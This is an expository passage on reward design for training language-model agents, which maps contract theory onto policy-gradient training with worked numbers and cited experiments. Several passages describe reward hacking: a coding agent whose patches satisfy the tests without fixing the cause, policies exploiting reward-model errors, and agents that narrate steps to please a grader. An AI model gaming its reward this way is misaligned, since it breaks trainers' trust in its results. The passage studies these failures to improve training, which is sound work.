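A trainer has to estimate the expected gradient from a limited number of attempts. Random variation in the reward makes these estimates more scattered without changing their average. Halving the typical error takes four times as many attempts, so noise increases the computing time needed for training, whereas with a risk-averse worker it increases the wages an employer must pay.

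Holmström's argument for dropping an uninformative signal has a counterpart here, which is an inference from the policy-gradient formula. Write *g* for the gradient term ∇ log π of an output, *x* for the signal already in use and *y* for the extra one. Suppose that for a given *x*, the chances of each *y* are the same whatever the output was. Let *R̄*(*x*) be the average of the reward *R*(*x*, *y*) over the possible values of *y*. Among outputs with the same *x*, the variation in *y* is unrelated to *g*, so

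E[*R*(*x*, *y*) · *g*] = E[*R̄*(*x*) · *g*]

Replacing the reward by its average therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The part that the replacement removes, *R* − *R̄*, averages zero for every output. It is uncorrelated with the rest and simply adds its own variance:

Var(*R* · *g*) = Var(*R̄* · *g*) + E[Var(*R* | *x*) · |*g*|²]

The last term cannot be negative, so the replacement never makes the estimate noisier. Holmström's proof uses the same averaging step, but there the benefit is a smaller risk premium.

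Suppose the reward is *R* = *x* + *y*, where *x* is the test score and *y* is the score from the grader that re-reads the test result and gets it wrong 10% of the time. For a given test result, *y* has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and mean 0.1 + 0.8*x*, so *R̄* is 0.1 + 1.8*x*. The trainer could get the same expected update without the extra 0.09 of variance by dropping the grader and multiplying the test score by 1.8. How much the extra variance matters depends on how often the agent passes. At a pass rate of 50%, the variance of 1.8*x* is 0.81, and the grader's errors add 11%. At a pass rate of 2%, the variance of 1.8*x* is only 0.064, and the errors make the total variance 2.4 times as large.

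The other half of the theorem, that every informative signal has value, doesn't automatically carry over to training rewards. A principal's goal is fixed and pay is only a means to it, but a training reward is what the optimiser increases, so adding a term can change the policy that training produces. Suppose the coding agent can investigate quietly, which passes the tests 80% of the time and gets the step grader's approval 50% of the time. It can also narrate every step, which passes 70% of the time and gets approval 90% of the time. Under *T* + 0.5*G*, quiet investigation scores 1.05 and narration scores 1.15, so training favours the method that passes less often. The same happens with any weight on *G* above 0.25. A smaller weight limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a benefit, because the gradient that *G* adds need not point towards more passes.

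### Difficulty as a baseline

A signal can reduce noise without changing the goal if its expected contribution to the gradient is zero. Task difficulty has this property, because shifting all the rewards for a task by the same amount leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The trainer can therefore subtract a baseline, a number that depends only on the task, from the rewards.

A policy early in training might do as well as the careless contractor, passing 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. If the trainer subtracts the overall pass rate of 0.4 from the reward, the variance of the result is 0.24, but it falls to 0.15 if the trainer subtracts 0.7 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones. The weights are then +0.9 for passing a hard task, +0.3 for passing an easy one, −0.1 for failing a hard one and −0.7 for failing an easy one. The wages in the contract that used difficulty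 had the same order.

Trainers rarely need to label difficulty in advance, because they can estimate it from the policy's own results. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), popularized by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, takes the average reward of several attempts at the same task as a baseline, subtracts it from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, that this method tends to underestimate how good a success is on hard tasks and overestimate it on easy ones.

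### Training on faulty checks

Researchers have measured the cost of noise by adding errors to an otherwise reliable check. Let *r*\* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r* be the verdict of the check. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the check accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, then

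E[*r* | *r*\*] = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · *r*\*

A baseline removes the constant FPR, leaving the correct reward multiplied by *J* = TPR − FPR, which is called Youden's index. *J* is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a coin toss.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out what this implies for GRPO. In its theoretical model, wrong solutions die out if *J* is positive, drift without direction if *J* is zero, and take over if *J* is negative. Training with a check that has *J* = 0.5 should take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. Rad, Filom and colleagues tested this theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped some of the test verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first try.

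| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of *J* matters as predicted, but *J* alone does not determine the final accuracy, since the two settings with *J* = 0.3 ended at different accuracies. Rad and colleagues cite their formulas for the final stage of convergence, but those formulas favour a check that never rejects correct answers, which did worse here. The variance of the reward better explains the difference. When only 12.8% of attempts are correct, a check that accepts 70% of wrong answers produces rewards with a variance of about 0.19, compared with 0.04 for a check that rejects 70% of correct ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation,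 so the first check gives less than half the learning signal for the same *J*.

Rad and colleagues also predict that noise changes only the speed of learning, not the final result, but 1,410 training steps were too few to test this. The prediction applies only to training without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles between its starting point and perfect accuracy. Where it settles depends on *J*, so noise also lowers final accuracy.

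Some policies learn well despite considerable random error in their rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems and inverted every test result for all attempts in some groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score on 90 validation problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with clean tests. At 30% the loss was about two points, and at 40% performance dropped substantially. The sample is small, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

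The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number. At a 10% error rate, inverting whole groups gave a best score of 89.1%, and inverting individual attempts gave 86.4%. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every weight in the update, so with error probability *p* the average update is 1 − 2*p* times the correct one. Inverting individual attempts scrambles the ranking within a group. Most of these comparisons used only one or two runs per setting.

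Tolerance of noise also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards inverted on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though *J* is still 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Some errors in real checks are about as harmless as independent random errors, even though they are not independent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied unit tests that were weak but not deliberately corrupted. These tests rewarded 8.82% of attempts that stronger tests would have rejected, and nearly half of these contained real bugs. The share did not grow during training, and accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. But the formula with *J* stops applying when errors depend on features of the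 answer that the policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi conclude that such errors can cause collapse even when they are rare at first, while random errors mostly slow learning.

### Gains from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that training on random rewards can improve a model's accuracy. This is unexpected because *J* and the expected gradient are both zero when the reward is a coin toss, so training should achieve nothing on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct and 24.1 when only answers that matched a wrong label were rewarded.

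The gains depended on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, uninformative and wrong rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected.

One clue was that the model often wrote its reasoning as Python code, although it could not run the code. Before training, 60.9% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. In a revised version, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a limit on how far one round of updates can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with probability 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but nothing stops it from rising to 1, because its upper limit is 1.08. Random rewards can therefore raise the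 probability of common choices more freely than they can lower it, which strengthens habits from earlier training.

Others have proposed different explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama but suggests that the Qwen model may have seen the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. The base model's starting score also probably understated its ability, because the test format did not suit it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) responds that its own training questions do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen's training data, but Qwen could still have memorised the test questions.

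Memorisation is unlikely to explain every case. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The results differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The rewards contained no information in either condition, so the difference must have come from behaviour that the instruction brought out.

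These results show that a training run can improve a model for reasons unrelated to its reward, not that an uninformative signal is valuable. A rise in a benchmark score after adding a signal is therefore weak evidence that the signal was informative. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with meaningless rewards as a control.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

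Removing noise doesn't guarantee fast learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences and then score a policy's outputs. It proves that learning is slow if the scores differ little between the outputs the policy is likely to produce, even if the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. The minimum time to achieve a given improvement scales inversely with the cube root of the reward's variance, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum ten times longer.

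This variance is different from the noise in the echoing grader. Razin and colleagues measure differences in reward between outputs, which the optimiser uses to improve the agent. The grader's errors also create differences in reward, but between outputs with the same test result, so they contain no useful information for the optimiser. A good reward has plenty of useful variance and little noise. A test suite that correctly fails all eight of an agent's attempts is perfectly accurate, but the agent learns nothing from them because they all get the same reward.

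To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a strong reward model in place of real human preferences. They built one perfectly accurate reward by shrinking the differences between this model's scores while preserving their order. This reward had a variance of 0.111, and the policy improved much more slowly when trained on it than on five learned reward models, which had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. Across all the rewards tested, the correlation with true improvement after one pass through the data was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own outputs. A measure combining variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

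During roughly the first two passes, some learned reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, their advantage faded, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited the models' mistakes. Accuracy therefore still matters, especially in long runs. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a reward can separate one policy's typical outputs well and another's poorly.

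In Holmström's model, compressing a signal without changing the order of its values would make no difference, because the principal would still learn as much from it and could adjust the pay for each value. In training, the size of the reward directly affects the update, so a model can learn at different speeds from two rewards that carry the same information.

Reinforcement learning researchers also call a reward "informative" when it speeds up learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) uses the word for rewards that help the learner sooner reach the best policy, which the teacher may already know. For example, if an agent has to cross a room and is rewarded only at the goal, the teacher can add rewards for moves in the right direction. A trainer who already sees the agent's path learns nothing new from these rewards about what the agent did, so they add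 no information in Holmström's sense. They help because the agent no longer has to stumble on the goal before it can learn anything.

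## Information about the action or about the value of the result

A trainer can see what the agent did but often can't see the value of the result, which is almost the reverse of an employer's position. The trainer therefore needs signals mainly about the value of the result, and hardly any about the agent's actions.

Holmström's principal knows which action to encourage. Careful work was better for the contractor's client than careless work, and the only difficulty was telling them apart. A trainer does not know in advance which of the many possible patches are good, and even a complete record of the agent's behaviour doesn't settle the question. This suggests that a training signal should provide information about the value of the result. Some economists have reached a similar conclusion about pay, using models that give the agent more freedom than Holmström's does.

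### Agents who can choose any distribution of results

Holmström's agent chooses how hard to work, and each level of effort produces a fixed distribution of results. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) lets the agent choose any distribution of results, at a cost that depends on the distribution.

In the simplest case, a project succeeds or fails, and the agent chooses the probability of success, *p*. Suppose a risk-neutral contractor's effort costs 50*p*² dollars and the contractor gets nothing for a failure. At *p* = 0.8, raising the chance of success by a percentage point costs about 80 cents of effort. A bonus of $80 for success makes that percentage point worth 80 cents, so the contractor stops at 0.8. With a $60 bonus, the contractor would stop at 0.6. The client can calculate the bonus without considering how informative success is about effort.

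With many possible results, the wage *w*(*x*) for each result *x* that the agent is supposed to produce must satisfy

*u*(*w*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*) + *m*

Here *c*(*x*) is the marginal cost of making *x* slightly more likely, and *m* is the same for every result. The agent's incentives therefore determine the whole pay schedule except for one constant. In Holmström's model, many schedules would discourage the agent from working a little less, and the principal can use likelihood ratios to find the one that imposes the least risk. A flexible agent can shift a little probability from any result to any other, and the need to deter all these shifts leaves the principal no such choice. Georgiadis and colleagues conclude that the information in a result plays no part in setting pay, with one narrow exception. If a result could never occur under the intended distribution, it proves that the agent chose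 a different one, and the pay for it must be low enough to deter that.

Pay also never falls as output rises, provided that better output distributions take more effort to produce. If the agent were paid more for a low output than for a high one, it could shift probability to the low output, earn more and save effort. In Holmström's model, pay can fall as output rises because a larger output is sometimes weaker evidence of effort.

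The two models are compatible because they describe agents with different options. Georgiadis and colleagues accept that real agents may have limited flexibility, and say their tools do not apply to most versions of Holmström's model.

### Paying for estimated value

The principal in that model can still observe the output. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021), in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, consider shareholders who cannot observe what they value, such as the true change in a firm's worth, but can observe sales records and other accounting data. Let *v* be what the principal values and *y* the observable signals. The manager chooses the joint distribution of *v* and *y*, which is how often each combination occurs. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun defend this assumption by noting that Amazon lists more than 80,000 business-advice titles, which managers would not need if they only had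 to decide how hard to try.

The manager's cost comes from Hébert (2018), *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt*, a study of how entrepreneurs should raise money. Let *g* be the distribution that the manager would choose without incentives, for example by not working. The cost of choosing another distribution *f* is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from *g*, the average under *f* of ln(*f*/*g*).

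If the contract can depend on *v* itself, the best pay *s* satisfies

1/*U*′(*s*) + *s* = *v* + constant

A risk-neutral manager's pay is then *v* less a fixed amount, as in Harris and Raviv's proof. A risk-averse manager's pay rises more slowly with *v* but still depends on nothing else. Once the contract can depend on *v*, a further measure has no value, however much it reveals about the manager's conduct. Holmström's principal could use such a measure to reduce risk, but here any extra variation in pay would lead the manager to spend effort making the readings that raise pay more common, with no gain to the shareholders.

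If the contract can depend only on *y*, the same formula holds with *v* replaced by its expected value given the signals, E[*v* | *y*]. A measure then improves the contract only if it changes the estimate of what the principal values.

Bonham and Riggs-Cragun also derive a rule for weighting several goals. If shareholders value each dollar of revenue and each dollar of cost equally, pay should depend on estimated revenue minus estimated cost, even if revenue is much noisier. An older theory gives more weight to precise measures, but in the new model precision affects the estimates instead of the weights on them. Suppose a trainer values readability one-fifth as much as correctness, and readability scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true readability. If everything is in standard units and the measures are unrelated, the best estimate of readability is half the score, so the score gets a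 weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The same model allows for window dressing, which improves a measure without improving what it is supposed to measure. Let *v* and *y* have a correlation of 0.5 when the manager has no incentives. Under the best contract for a risk-neutral manager, *y* rises by 0.5 standard deviations and *v* by only 0.25. The manager still inflates *y*, but shareholders anticipate this and halve *y* when they estimate *v*, so their estimate is right on average.

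The right weight on a measure can change sign depending on how well the measure predicts the result. Suppose each unit of future return is worth $2, direct evidence about returns is unavailable, and spending has a correlation of ρ with returns. Each dollar of spending should then change the manager's measured profit by 2ρ − 1 dollars. This is a loss of the full dollar if ρ is 0, no change if ρ is 0.5, and a gain if ρ is higher. By analogy, a coding agent's tool calls use computing time but may predict a better fix, so the right weight on their number could be negative, zero or positive.

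Evidence from executive pay doesn't clearly favour either theory of weighting. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun see the widespread use of net income as support for their theory, although firms may also use it because it is simple and audited. Their paper cites a finding by Core, Guay and Verrecchia that noisier measures get less relative weight in cash pay, as the older theory predicts, but more in total pay.

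### The KL penalty as a cost of effort

Hébert's cost closely resembles the KL penalty in training. The policy replaces the manager's distribution *f*, and the frozen reference policy replaces *g*. The main difference is that a trainer can set the strength of the penalty.

Costs of this kind also differ from those in the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, where better results always cost more. Krähmer (2026) points out in *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* that divergences do not have this property. A coding agent incurs a KL penalty whether it becomes better or worse than the reference. The argument that pay rises with output therefore fails, but the separate condition on pay for each result still holds because it doesn't depend on which results are costly.

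*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* maps contract design onto alignment with a KL penalty. It pairs the roles much as Stańczak and colleagues do, with the user's satisfaction as the principal's payoff and the model's full response as the outcome. Limits on the size of the reward correspond to limits on pay. Unlike in the classical model, the agent directly chooses the distribution of outcomes, as in flexible moral hazard.

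For a fixed prompt, let π₀(*a*) be the probability that the reference policy gives to output *a*, and let *r*(*a*) be its reward. With a penalty of strength β, the best response is

π*ᵣ*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) · exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the training objective, which becomes

E[*r*] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β log *Z* − β · KL(π‖π*ᵣ*)

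The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π*ᵣ* and positive otherwise, so π*ᵣ* is the unique best policy. If β is 0.25 and one patch earns 0.25 more than another, training multiplies the ratio of the first patch's probability to the second's by *e* ≈ 2.7.

Now suppose the trainer wants valuable results and also counts drift from the reference as a real loss, measured by the same penalty. The trainer's objective is then E[*v*] − β · KL(π‖π₀). Setting *r* = *v* gives the policy the same objective, so the ideal reward is the value of the result.

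The two principles are closer here than they first appear. Taking logarithms of the best response gives

*r*(*a*) = β · log(π*ᵣ*(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) + constant

A trainer who already knew the desired policy could therefore base the reward, as Holmström's principal does, on a likelihood ratio comparing desired with default behaviour. If the target is the ideal policy, this ratio gives back the value *v*, up to a constant. But a trainer usually doesn't know the ideal policy and needs some evidence about *v* to find it.

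The ideal reward changes if the trainer doesn't count drift as a loss. *Reward Shaping* gives an example in which a user rates a neutral political answer at 2 and a left-leaning one at 1, but the reference model gives the neutral answer only 10% of the time. With β = 1, training on the user's own ratings raises this to 23%. Rewards of 3 and 0 raise it to 69%. When rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum *B*, the best scheme gives *B* to every answer above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold equals the average satisfaction under the resulting policy.

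In the experiments, which steered models while they wrote instead of retraining them, a smoothed version of this scheme had the highest average reward in all six main comparisons. In GPT-4's evaluations, its answers tied or beat the alternatives in about two-thirds of pairings. This supports exaggerating the reward when the reference model has a strong bias. But the scheme also caps rewards to limit drift. Which reward is better depends on what the penalty protects. If the penalty preserves abilities that the reward does not measure, drift is a loss and exaggeration can go too far.

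### An estimate in place of the value

Bonham and Riggs-Cragun write about accounting, but their result carries over to training with a little algebra. Let the reward be *r*(*y*) = E[*v* | *y*], the estimated value given all the signals in use. The same patch may get different scores on different days, so what matters to the optimiser is its average reward, E[*r*(*y*) | *a*]. This equals the patch's average value, E[*v* | *a*], if

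E[*v* | *y*, *a*] = E[*v* | *y*]

If the output provides no information about its value beyond what the signals provide, training on an estimate of the value based on those signals has the same expected gradient as training on the value itself, whatever the policy. A further signal belongs in the reward if it changes the estimate.

Suppose *v* is 1 if a patch removes the bug at its cause without causing damage elsewhere, and 0 otherwise. The table shows invented numbers for the tests and the reviewer. The reward for each combination is the estimated value, and the last column gives the best response to that reward with β = 0.25.

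| Signals | Estimated value, used as reward | Share of patches before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, reviewer approves | 0.95 | 30% | 82% |
| Tests pass, reviewer objects | 0.60 | 20% | 13% |
| Tests fail, reviewer approves | 0.30 | 10% | 2% |
| Tests fail, reviewer objects | 0.05 | 40% | 3% |

The share of genuine fixes rises from 45.5% to 86%. With the tests alone, the estimates would be 0.81 for a pass and 0.10 for a failure, and the share would reach only 77%. The reviewer therefore belongs in the reward. The grader that only re-reads the test results does not, because it would leave all these estimates unchanged.

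No weighted sum of the two signals can reproduce this reward, because approval raises the estimate by 0.35 after a pass but by only 0.25 after a failure. Equal weights would be even worse, because they would give the second and third rows the same reward, although a genuine fix is twice as likely in the second.

A trainer who ignored drift and kept rewards between 0 and 1 would use the threshold scheme, giving a reward of 1 for the top row and 0 for the rest. The share of genuine fixes would rise to 92%, but the divergence from the reference policy would grow from 0.65 to 1.00. The reviewer's opinion of a failed patch would not affect the reward, even though it changes the estimate. The same happened with the contractor whose pay could not fall below zero.

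The condition on the output often fails. Two patches might both pass the tests and be approved, though one repairs the cause and the other handles only the tested inputs. A sufficiently expert reader could tell them apart, but both get the same reward. If the patch alone determines whether the bug is gone, a trainer who could observe *v* would reach 98% genuine fixes in this example, compared with 86% for one using the estimate.

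In theory, the estimate remains accurate. If each patch always gets the same signals, the best response multiplies the probabilities of any two patches with identical signals by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same as in the reference policy. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun prove the corresponding result for their manager. An estimate made from the reference model's patches is then the best reward available from these signals. Real optimisers don't follow the formula exactly, and training can change the proportions, which would make the estimate wrong.

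Medical researchers face the same problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that replaces the outcome patients care about. A trial might measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take years. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a valid surrogate must capture the treatment's entire effect on the true outcome. This means that once doctors know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient received must not improve their prediction of the outcome. This is the condition above, with the treatment in place of the output and the surrogate in place of the signals.

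A signal can correlate strongly with a result and still be a poor surrogate for it. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. Yet in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients who took these drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. Likewise, passing the tests may predict a genuine fix in patches by human programmers but not in patches by a coding agent. Training is also a harsher test of a surrogate than a drug trial, because a trial compares a few treatments, while an optimiser searches through many outputs for those with the best signals.

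### When errors depend only on the value

An imperfect signal can replace the value under conditions other than Prentice's. Like Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, separates the true outcome from the performance measure, but assumes the agent can influence the measure only by changing the outcome. The formula with Youden's index *J* relied on the same assumption, since a check's errors depended only on whether the answer was correct.

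Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of genuine fixes and 20% of other patches, and half of all patches are genuine fixes. The estimated value is 0.82 after approval and 0.11 after an objection. The average reward is then about 0.75 for a genuine fix and 0.25 for any other patch. This gap is about half what it would be if the trainer could observe the value. The reward favours the right patches, but the trainer should roughly double it to get the policy that observing the value would produce. The estimate is therefore the right reward under Prentice's condition but too weak under Xia's.

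Xia also compares performance measures across a wide range of pay problems, with both classic and flexible agents. If the true outcome has only two values, such as fixed and not fixed, one measure is at least as good as another in all these problems exactly when adding noise to the first could produce the second. This is also the standard condition for one source of information to be at least as good as another for every decision. So for two-valued outcomes, the measure that is better for judging value is also better for providing incentives.

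### Tool-call logs when the value is known

The two principles usually lead to the same choice of signals, because evidence of careful work is also evidence of a good result. They differ when the trainer already knows the value of the result. Suppose a trainer knows for certain whether each patch is a genuine fix, and can see from the tool-call log whether the agent reproduced the bug before editing the code. Careful work produces a genuine fix 80% of the time and careless work 40% of the time. The agent reproduces the bug 90% of the time when it works carefully and 30% of the time when it works carelessly, whether or not the fix succeeds.

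| Observation | Likelihood ratio of careful to careless work | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix, bug reproduced | 6 | 1 |
| No fix, bug reproduced | 1 | 0 |
| Genuine fix, bug not reproduced | 0.29 | 1 |
| No fix, bug not reproduced | 0.05 | 0 |

Under Holmström's principle, pay should depend on the log as well as the result, because the log changes the likelihood ratio for a given result. A risk-averse contractor would even earn more for a careful-looking failure than for a fix made without reproducing the bug. This makes sense if the client wants careful work and the contractor can only choose between two ways of working, because the fix was probably luck and paying for luck adds risk.

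Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's result excludes the log from the reward, because both genuine fixes have the same value and so should earn the same reward. Careful work still earns more on average, at 0.8 per attempt compared with 0.4 for careless work. Rewarding the log too would encourage the agent to reproduce bugs even when the cause is obvious, and would penalize a better method that the trainer had not thought of.

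There is a reasonable case for using the log in training. A policy can in principle have any distribution over outputs, but its outputs depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes one patch more likely also changes its behavior on other tasks. In this respect the policy resembles Holmström's agent, who has only a few options. Rewarding a lucky fix might reinforce careless behavior that later causes failures on bugs nobody checks. The trainer would then want to reward reproducing the bug because doing so predicts how well the agent will do on other tasks.

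That argument depends on a broader definition of value. If the trainer cares about future tasks, a fix on this task is only part of *v*, and the log may improve the estimate of the rest. Whether it does depends on how habits carry over between tasks, which is an empirical question. If *v* already covers everything the trainer cares about, the case for excluding the log from the goal is stronger. Training has no risk premium that the log could reduce, although the log might still help reduce the variance of the updates. A log showing that the agent deleted a user's files is different, because the deletion is damage that lowers the value of the result.

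## Outcome checks and step-by-step supervision

The argument about tool-call logs applies to any score on the steps of a solution. If a trainer already knows how valuable the result is, a step score can't improve the estimate of that value, even if it reveals a lot about how the agent worked. Most trainers have only a weaker check on the result, such as a test suite or an answer key, so whether a step grader is worth adding depends on what that check misses.

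### When a step score changes the estimate

If the check is exact and the trainer cares only about the result, the estimated value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with or without a step score. Scoring the steps may still speed up training by identifying which parts of a long attempt to reinforce. The reward rule from the previous section, E[*v* | signals], therefore predicts that step scores will reduce the number of attempts needed in training but won't raise the accuracy that a long enough run would reach.

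A trainer building a maths tutor wants sound explanations as well as right answers. Even an exact answer key can provide little evidence about the explanation. If 12% of right answers rest on a faulty step, a reliable step grader can identify them, but the answer key can't. Training on answers alone should therefore produce about as many right answers as training with the step grader, but worse reasoning.

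The check may also pass wrong work or fail correct work. The table shows the estimated value of a patch under two invented test suites, where half of all patches are genuine fixes. The weak suite passes 90% of genuine fixes and 20% of other patches. The strong suite passes 99% of genuine fixes and 1% of other patches. A step grader approves the work behind 80% of genuine fixes and 40% of other patches. Its errors are independent of the tests' errors.

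| Signals | Estimated value, weak tests | Estimated value, strong tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, grader approves | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| Tests pass, grader objects | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Tests fail, grader approves | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Tests fail, grader objects | 0.04 | 0.003 |

After a pass, the same grader's opinion moves the estimate by 30 percentage points with the weak tests but by only about 2 with the strong ones.

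### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of outcome checks and step-by-step supervision on a language task, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong on 1,319 test problems. They also asked people to check the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each system, and calculated the share with at least one wrong step.

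Their outcome-based training trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right number. They supervised the process in two ways, by training the model to imitate solutions written by people and by using a reward model trained on human labels that marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. They also trained an outcome reward model, which predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer. At test time, each system generated 96 solutions to each problem, then chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

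| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
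| Imitation, then reinforcement with the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement with the step reward model | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first four rows fit the predictions fairly well. Systems trained only on final answers got nearly as many answers right as those that imitated people, but their reasoning was worse. The reasoning figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 22.8% if one rater were enough.

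The last two rows are the cleanest test of step labels, because both systems started from the same imitation training. Human labels on the steps gave no visible advantage on either measure. One reason is that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the right-or-wrong answer labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to the dataset.

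Step labels did much better in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which used harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. The team collected 800,000 human judgments on individual steps and trained a reward model based on GPT-4 to predict them. They scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. Choosing the highest-scoring solution solved 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

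The two large models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled comparison. The large step model replaced the human labellers and labelled the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Small reward models trained on its step labels outperformed those trained on its whole-solution labels at every amount of data. The step labels stopped at the first mistake, so the only extra information they contained was the location of that mistake. Models trained on the whole-solution labels outperformed those trained on labels from an answer key, probably because an answer key marks a solution correct even if it reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

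Lightman and colleagues used the reward models to choose among finished solutions when no answer key was available. In that setting, the steps are valuable evidence about whether the answer is right. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their result is therefore weaker evidence for adding step scores to a training reward that already includes an answer key.

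### Step rewards that keep the best policy

When the check is exact and only the result matters, a trainer wants step rewards that speed up learning without changing the goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to construct them in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The trainer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. A step from *s* to *s*′ then earns a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

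*F*(*s*, *s*′) = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The potential is zero once the attempt is over. A trainer who discounts later rewards multiplies Φ(*s*′) by the discount factor.

For the coding agent, the potential could be a rough estimate of the chance that the attempt will pass the tests. Suppose it starts at 0.4. The table shows two attempts of three steps each.

| Careful attempt | Potential after the step | Bonus | Hasty attempt | Potential after the step | Bonus |
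|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug | 0.5 | +0.1 | Guesses which file is at fault | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Finds the cause | 0.8 | +0.3 | Edits that file | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Submits a patch | 0 | −0.8 | Submits a patch | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total | | −0.4 | Total | | −0.4 |

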